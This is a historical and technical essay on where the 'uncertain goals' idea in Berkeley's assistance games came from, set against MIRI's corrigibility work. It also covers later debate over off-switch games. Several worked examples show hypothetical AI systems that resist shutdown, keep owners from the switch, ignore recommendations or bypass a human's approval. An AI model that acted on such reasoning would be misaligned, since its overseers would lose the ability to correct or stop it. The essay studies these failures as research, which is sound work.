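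According to Hadfield-Menell, Russell brought back the problem and the two of them worked out the solution afterwards. He told the Future of Life Institute that they first asked what a machine that did the right thing would look like in theory. They saw badly specified objectives as a bug in the theory itself. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions over time, starts with a reward function that comes from outside the model. He thought starting this way had been a reasonable way to make progress but had "put blinders on the field". They changed the model so that the machine does not know the true objective and has to learn it from a person.

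Hadfield-Menell described the result to Filan as the smallest extension of the Markov decision process that adds a second player who doesn't know the objective. His account is close to the mixed history, in which the danger prompted the work and the mathematics came from within the field. But it gives IRL a smaller part than the 2016 paper does. The paper starts from two faults in IRL, while he remembers starting from a fault in the standard model of planning.

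He also had a reason from his own work. When he did research on motion planning, his job was to make the tests, simulations and robots do what he wanted. Mistakes in a laboratory can be corrected, so nobody needed a theory of how to do this. Once systems leave the laboratory, their designers often have to get the details right the first time.

Hadfield-Menell cannot say what happened before Russell came home. If Russell had picked up the idea of uncertain goals from a draft or a conversation and then raised it in a meeting, Hadfield-Menell would still remember the two of them thinking the problem through together. People also tend to forget where an idea like this came from, because it seems obvious afterward. In another interview that year, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), he said that a researcher's dream is to find things so obvious that "you can't imagine not thinking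 of them in hindsight". The 2016 paper treats giving the robot a fixed objective with unknown content as an easy fix that needs no citation.

### Motives that the 2016 paper left out

Filan asked about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine, which he said he had not found in the first paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that these limits were part of the motivation for the paper but "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

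He was thinking of the people who will specify goals for much more advanced systems. In the game, these people are the human player, who chooses what to tell the machine with its later behaviour in mind. They cannot tell it everything, because nobody can imagine every situation it will meet. A machine that can change the world quickly on the basis of limited information about people's goals is dangerous. The published paper illustrates planning around the robot's learning with a human who makes coffee and staples.

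This weakens two inferences from the papers. The first paper may begin with IRL because its reviewers would accept that, regardless of which idea came first. Hadfield-Menell also recalls that the authors thought of existential risk as close to a taboo subject, which would have given them a reason to cite little of the literature on it. That only partly explains their citations, since they did cite Bostrom.

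Some evidence from the time supports his account. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that solving the problem has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity". In the abstract for a February 2017 talk at Cambridge, which did not have to pass conference review, Hadfield-Menell explicitly mentions the potential existential risk from superhuman intelligence.

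### How the off-switch paper began

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the off-switch paper had a second origin besides *Corrigibility*. Russell had been talking about existential risk to other AI researchers, who kept replying that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off. Russell and his students thought it fairly clear that a machine with a task has a reason to stay switched on, and they wanted to show this with mathematics that was hard to dispute. This explains why the paper cites a recorded debate and a news article. Hadfield-Menell doubts that the paper changed many minds, because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns.

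His statement about *Corrigibility* is direct testimony that a MIRI text inspired a Berkeley paper. There is little reason to doubt him, because the off-switch paper had compared its game with MIRI's shutdown problem four years before he spoke. Skinner would still ask whether he was naming a fashionable source. He was speaking to a friend from graduate school, on a podcast about existential risk from AI that the Long Term Future Fund paid for, and its audience would have been pleased to hear MIRI credited.

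He says they took the question from MIRI. He describes translating some of MIRI's ideas into "an assistance game style framework", which means that the framework, including the robot's uncertainty about its goal, already existed. This is consistent with the paper, which does not mention MIRI's argument against uncertain utility functions.

His memory of the paper's contents is less reliable. In 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that it had examined what happens when a robot overestimates or underestimates how rational people are, and that it is better to err towards underestimating. In 2021 he could not remember which error was safer and said he would have to look it up. The published paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contains no such comparison. Its section on design varies how uncertain the robot is about what the human wants. He may have been thinking of a draft. People probably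 remember where a project started more easily than which way a result went, but this is still a reason not to rely heavily on his exact words about 2014.

### How inverse reward design began

Hadfield-Menell traced inverse reward design (IRD) to the group's own earlier work. The researchers had argued in two papers that a robot should be uncertain about its objective, and they then had to say what kind of uncertainty it should have. He told Filan that AI researchers must have had a reason for stating goals as reward functions. The group concluded that a written reward function must contain a lot of information about the intended one. They could have reached this conclusion without Yudkowsky's sentence about hypotheses and definitions.

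He also recalled that planning for the worst case "totally failed" the first time he tried it because the candidate reward functions had no common reference point, and that he took a long time to find this out.

Soares had warned about a closely related problem of scale in 2015. Hadfield-Menell seems to have found his version by debugging two years later, although by then his group knew MIRI's work on shutdown. So one group could run into a problem that the other had more or less described, even when the two were in contact.

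### MIRI's side

Yudkowsky's opinion of his 2001 design is well documented, and he had given up nearly all of it by 2006. No one has found a statement in which he or anyone else at MIRI claims to have given Berkeley the idea of uncertain goals. That means little, because nobody has yet searched MIRI's newsletters and posts from 2014 to 2016 for one.

The October 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy published is useful testimony because it took place before anyone had a claim to make. In it, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He was more interested in gathering people who would do research than "people who are going to be influential on someone else". Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, also expected that nobody else would make the technical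 progress. But he added that technical research got more traction with academics than strategy did, and that MIRI was looking for technical people to invite to its workshops.

A few months before Russell's Metro ride, MIRI's leaders did not expect academics to take up the subject and were not mainly trying to persuade them. They probably weren't trying to bring the idea of uncertain goals to Berkeley at that time, but Russell could still have read about it on his own.

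A guest at a workshop might also have heard about something unrelated to learning what people want. For example, the one result that Muehlhauser mentions, from the November 2012 workshop, was Christiano's work on probabilistic metamathematics, in which a logical system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about itself.

### A timeline of contact

| Date | Event | What could have reached Berkeley |
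|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Russell and Norvig's textbook describes Yudkowsky's views | The problem |
| October 2013 | Muehlhauser starts a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* | The problem and the solution, if Russell saw a draft |
| Early 2014 | Russell has his idea on the Metro, by his own account | |
| Mid-2014 | Russell returns and talks to Hadfield-Menell about value alignment | The problem, and perhaps the solution |
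| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | The problem and the solution |
| November 2014 | Russell writes on Edge about badly chosen objectives, and MIRI then quotes him | Nothing: this went from Berkeley to MIRI |
| January 2015 | Soares and colleagues present *Corrigibility* | The shutdown problem, with an argument against uncertain goals |
| Mid-2015 | Hadfield-Menell makes value alignment his main subject | |
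| 2016 | The first assistance-game paper appears | |

Whether Bostrom's book could have been Russell's source for uncertain objectives depends on what Russell thought of on the train. His sabbatical dates the ride fairly well, to a time when the book existed only as a draft, and none of these accounts includes Russell among the draft's readers. If he thought of uncertain objectives that evening, the published book came too late to be his source. If he thought only of the purpose of AI that evening and of uncertainty later, he and Hadfield-Menell had two years to read about the sealed envelope before their own paper appeared. Russell's recollections date from 2022, too late to settle which of these happened.

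By the end of that period, Russell also knew at least one person who had expressed the solution mathematically. In 2015 he published an article on research priorities for AI with Dewey, who had written a formula for value learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark. The article doesn't show that they discussed the formula, but their collaboration makes it hard to argue that Russell had no access to the idea before the first assistance game.

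It is also unclear from the accounts when Russell first dealt with MIRI itself. An advisory post or a workshop before the sabbatical would strengthen the case for descent, but the same contact in late 2015 would add little to what he could have learned from books.

### The term "value alignment"

Yudkowsky wrote about Friendliness, and Dewey and Bostrom wrote about value learning. The Berkeley papers use the term "value alignment". If Hadfield-Menell remembers correctly, Russell was using that phrase by mid-2014, but it was so common by 2018 that Hadfield-Menell may have added it to an older memory.

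In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the term to Wiener's warning and say that a robot "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment". Taken literally, this is the mistake their coffee example warns against. The abstract for Hadfield-Menell's 2017 talk avoids it by defining the problem as working out another agent's preferences and acting in accordance with them. By 2018 he was describing his research as designing algorithms that learn and pursue the goals of "users, designers, and society in general". This widened the scope from one person to society, closer to what Yudkowsky had been writing about since 2001.

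MIRI's research agenda from the same period also had "aligning" in its title. The shared word suggests that the two groups had begun to join the same conversation, but it is not evidence that they shared the idea of uncertain goals, because a machine given exactly the right reward function would be aligned without being uncertain about its goals.

### Who paid for the work

The first assistance-game paper acknowledges the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It also thanks a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency, along with the Defense Sciences Office, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and Russell's Center for Human Compatible AI. Hadfield-Menell had a National Science Foundation fellowship. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute again and add the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder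 already interested in AI risk.

This shows that people worried about advanced AI were paying for some of the research by 2016. They could have influenced how much time the group spent on the subject, which would fit the mixed history. But a grant is poor evidence that the funder supplied the idea, and Open Philanthropy would be an unlikely funder to pass on MIRI's ideas. Holden Karnofsky, who later led it, had called the 2013 meeting because he and two others often said that MIRI had a bad strategy.

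Hadfield-Menell gave his 2018 account to an organisation that had funded his work and cared about existential risk, so he had some reason to put that risk near the start of his story. But the Cambridge abstract, written a year earlier for engineers, suggests that he didn't invent the motive for his hosts.

### What outsiders have claimed

Other writers have said less about the lineage than one might expect. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell from a programme that gave him a fellowship, states that AI writers had long hypothesised that a machine would disable its own off switch, and that he and his colleagues proved this in 2017. The profile is right that the problem is older than the paper, but it omits the paper's more original half, a proof that a robot uncertain about its goals has a reason to leave the switch alone. The dispute is about whether that half has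 a history outside Berkeley.

According to a review on the Alignment Forum, Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* traces where many of the field's ideas came from. Its last part discusses how AI systems could optimise for objectives that people often don't know themselves, and covers inverse reinforcement learning alongside imitation learning and learning from preferences. This groups the Berkeley work with other machine learning methods, where its mathematics belongs, but does not address who gave Russell the idea. *AI and Uncertainty* presents the idea as Russell's own revelation on a train, and relies on his word for that.

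## How each side later judged the other's version

Since 2017, Yudkowsky and others connected with MIRI have argued that the Berkeley models do not make an AI accept correction, and Russell has replied that they misunderstand his proposal. People can share an idea and still disagree about how well it works, so we cannot infer from the dispute alone whether there were two ideas. But the dispute does clarify what each side wanted uncertain goals to do.

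### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection is in *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a reference website he wrote for. The page describes the state of research "as of 2017". He grants that an AI unsure of its goal can have a reason to let people switch it off, but he thinks it will usually do better by staying on, learning what people want by watching them, and then doing it.

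Suppose the gardening robot is laying a lawn when its owner reaches for the off switch. It concludes that she does not want a lawn and considers the two remaining goals, vegetables and flowers, equally likely. The right garden is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the robot shuts down, its owner will do the gardening herself, less well, and the result will be worth 6. If it keeps running, it can watch her until it knows which garden she wants, but the delay reduces the garden's value by 1.

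| What the robot does | Value by the robot's own estimate |
|---|---|
| Plants only vegetables, or only flowers | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Plants half of each | 5 |
| Shuts down and leaves the garden to its owner | 6 |
| Keeps running, learns what she wants, then plants it | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Without the last option, the robot would shut down, because although it thinks its owner is the worse gardener, she knows what she wants. With that option, it keeps her away from the switch.

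This does little harm if she really wants vegetables or flowers. But suppose she cares most about an old oak tree, which none of the robot's hypotheses include, and the robot plans to cut it down to let in more light. Her protests can only shift probability between vegetables and flowers. Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn, she cannot give it any reason to stop. A robot that foresees this will resist shutdown from the start.

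Yudkowsky considered making the AI believe that it could not learn any more, but found that this would not help. The AI defers only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on the correct goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could show which goal is correct, the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that this averaging is optimal for a learner that has finished learning.

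Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged that the robot in the off-switch game might disable its switch and learn some other way, and they planned to study repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model. The two sides therefore agreed about what such a robot might do, but Hadfield-Menell's group treated this as a gap in a small model, while Yudkowsky thought it meant that a sufficiently advanced AI with uncertain goals would resist correction just as much as one with a fixed goal.

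Arbital traces the problem to analyzing another shutdown scheme, an alternative to utility indifference, and mentions inverse reinforcement learning only briefly. So the objection seems to have come from work on the shutdown problem, not from reading the Berkeley papers.

### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey showed how a single programming mistake can remove a robot's reason to defer. Carey was then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, which announced the paper on 31 August 2017.

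In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot decides whether to follow her advice. A robot that works properly will follow it, because the recommendation gives it information about θ. One robot in ten, however, has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This comes to 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot ignores the recommendation.

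In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These games alone reduce the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The human can't gain more than 2 in any of the others, so she loses on average whatever she recommends.

Carey then gave the human an off switch. A faulty robot that can choose whether to obey the switch carries on as before. But if the designers build the robot to shut down on command regardless of what it believes, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that ignores her. She gets 1 from the nine robots in ten that work and 0 from the others, an average of 0.9.

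A faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so they do nothing useful. Carey also tried a simple version of utility indifference, but the robot still avoided the switch if doing so brought even a slight benefit.

MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes these as four scenarios in which CIRL violates the four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had set. This is a little unfair to the Berkeley model, because the plain value learner in Carey's paper violates only one condition, by ignoring an order to shut down. The other violations occur after Carey adds a compulsory off switch and, in some cases, a reward for shutting down.

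Carey pointed out that the off-switch theorem assumes a correct prior and reward function, and called the Berkeley theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. He did not reject CIRL, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within it.

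MIRI's *Corrigibility* had already made a similar objection to uncertain utility functions in general before the first assistance game appeared. The similarity suggests that MIRI regarded the Berkeley proposal as a familiar idea.

### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in October 2022 in a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, first explained Yudkowsky's objection and then published comments from both men. (CHAI is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.)

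Alexander imagined an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. In Alexander's comic version, the AI asks people's favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

Russell replied that an AI could end up like this only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except a few absurd ones. An AI with a broad prior would gradually converge on what people want, and until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action, and that people might object to it, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line. Unless the AI was certain that waiting was harmless, it would have a reason to let people decide whether it should wait, too.

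Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop investigating without becoming certain of its goal. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He thought that for any learning rule anyone knows how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

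Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that an AI maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. He thought people would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

This reply assumes that an error in the goal causes only a small loss. The gardening robot could be right about every plant its owner likes except the oak, and that mistake would still be disastrous for her. Russell measured how close two goals are by their results, while Yudkowsky worried about goals that look nearly right but have terrible results when an AI maximises them. Neither gave much reason to think one kind of error is more likely than the other.

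The two sides agreed more about the value of learning goals. Russell rejected the complaint that learning only moves the problem to choosing a learning rule. He answered that writing down a method for finding square roots is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. A perfect rule could produce what he calls a sovereign, an AI that acts well without needing correction. But if the designers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI would not let them fix it.

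In another reply, Yudkowsky returned to the problem he had addressed in 2001. Russell had objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game, saying it was true only of AI based on deep learning. Yudkowsky conceded part of the point, but said that we can train a system to produce a certain image on a webcam without knowing how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the camera. External reference semantics was meant to capture this difference between an indicator of a goal and the goal itself.

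According to Alexander, the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, he thought Yudkowsky's argument made sense, and if not, Russell's did. Yudkowsky and Russell both accepted that an AI with a fixed, known goal would not want people to switch it off. They disagreed about whether people can write a prior and a learning rule good enough for this not to matter.

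### Shah and Chan

Rohin Shah, who has written about assistance games with Russell, described CEV as poetry in English about what we want, and assistance games as poetry in mathematics about the same thing. Neither is a method for building the AI. The comparison fits the machine's aim, since in both the machine pursues what people want while remaining unsure what that is. But CEV idealises people's wishes, while the assistance game takes the human's reward as given.

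Shah was not worried that a fully informed assistant would refuse to be switched off. He argued that if a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, the parents who care most about it will not kill themselves. He also expected an assistant to spend a long time learning before it stopped deferring. If it had a billion years to act, a thousand years of learning would use a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it gave the assistant more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

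This argument holds only if the AI's hypotheses include the truth. If the gardening robot's hypotheses leave out the oak, a thousand years of watching its owner would not teach it about the oak. Shah recognised that a slightly wrong model of how people behave might lead to catastrophe, though he doubted that an AI could easily overlook the evidence that people do not want to be murdered.

Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, warned against treating the centre as having a single agenda. He roughly estimated that fewer than half its members focused on the safety of highly advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games. Chan was closer to Yudkowsky on the question, and he mentioned an informal survey by another student in which two-thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. He didn't say how many people answered, so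 the survey shows only that the disagreement was not simply between Berkeley and MIRI.

Chan saw uncertain goals mainly as an explanation of why people want an off switch, not as a design for an AI. People want to be able to stop the machine because they doubt it will do what they want. This is close to Yudkowsky's view on Arbital. He calls uncertainty over utility functions a necessary step, because an AI without it cannot represent the possibility that its designers guessed its goal wrongly, but he thinks the step is not enough.

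### Later off-switch games

Some of the later criticism came from researchers who had worked on assistance games themselves. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed three assumptions of the off-switch game: that there is only one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her is free. (Rachel Freedman had written about assistance games with Russell and Shah.)

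If a robot proposes an action in the first round of a 100-round game and the human tells it to shut down, it may do better to stay on and propose something else, though it would obey if no rounds were left. Freedman and Gleave restored the robot's deference by letting the human also answer "wait", so that an order to shut down means she does not want any of the alternatives either. If asking has a downside, the robot will sometimes act without asking, but few people would want an assistant that asked before every minor action, such as picking up a mug.

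Freedman and Gleave found that their disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to do what the human had just rejected. This supports Russell's expectation of caution, but only for robots whose hypotheses include the truth. One commenter on the post observed that an assistance game lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms those beliefs.

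Russell later helped write a paper on a different limitation. *The Off-Switch Game* had noted that a robot might know exactly what the human wants and still need an off switch, because the human might know something about the world that the robot doesn't. The later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

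In one of their examples, an AI writes code to delete some of a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the AI cannot tell her which type it has written.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

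If the AI always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The user then knows the code is newer whenever the AI asks, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI bypass a perfectly rational human half the time.

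Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. If she can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is always a best plan in which it never defers. This is similar to fully updated deference, although here the AI acts alone because that serves their common goal. Garber and colleagues cite the Arbital page for further reasons that an AI might avoid shutdown over many rounds. They also warn that the shared payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people want, so a plan that is best by those payoffs may still be undesirable. This brings them closer to MIRI's position than Russell was in his 2022 replies.

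Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a problem that arises even when the robot's hypotheses include the truth. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the first shape requires the next block to go on the side, while for the second the side and the top are equally good. The human wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a probability of 30%, and puts the block on the side. A robot using ordinary IRL expects someone who wanted the second shape to do this half the time, so it calculates

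0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it builds that one. If the robot instead assumes that the human chooses her moves to inform it, it reasons that she would have used the top if she had wanted the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because, in the class of games they study, the human can get any goal she wants, whatever the robot believed at first. But the robot must have considered that goal. If she wanted a third shape, this robot would have the same difficulty as the gardening robot with the oak.

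MIRI's concern with corrigibility is broader. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about the online resources for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, links corrigibility to MIRI's confidence that aligning AI is difficult.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and his 2001 design

Yudkowsky's later objection also applies to external reference semantics. The AI he described in 2001 could become so confident that it would ignore its programmers' objections. If its hypotheses about Friendliness omitted something important, the programmers could not add it by protesting. He had already seen part of this problem in the crisis of Bayesian affirmation, where the AI's trust in its programmers comes from the programmers themselves.

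The 2001 design included two defences that the Berkeley models lack: causal validity semantics, and safeguards against failures in the AI's own reasoning. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks for a similar safeguard, in which the AI expects its conclusions about its goal to be wrong even after accounting for that expectation, and treats an attempt to shut it down as a sign of such an error. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. He had described such self-doubt in prose in 2001, but by 2017 he considered it an open problem.

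Yudkowsky wanted the AI he described in 2001 to outgrow its programmers eventually, so if it stopped deferring to them because it had correctly understood Friendliness, it would be working as intended. His later criticism therefore applies mainly to using uncertain goals as protection against a badly designed AI, and much less to using them in an AI that learns the right goal.

Both sides think an AI should be uncertain about its goal, which people know more about than it does. In an assistance game, people correct the AI's beliefs about what the human wants. Yudkowsky also wants people to be able to correct the AI's prior and learning rule, which are fixed in an assistance game.

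This difference is poor evidence against descent, because researchers can borrow an idea and use it for a narrower purpose. By 2006 Yudkowsky had disowned nearly all his positive proposals from 2001, so he would probably have criticised the Berkeley version wherever it came from. Shah's comparison is equally poor evidence for descent, since two groups that wanted machines to serve people could have arrived at similar aims independently. Neither the Arbital page nor Yudkowsky's published replies to Russell mention *Creating Friendly AI*. If he thought Russell had taken the idea from him, the exchange was a natural place to say so, though he had little reason to claim credit for a solution he thought inadequate.
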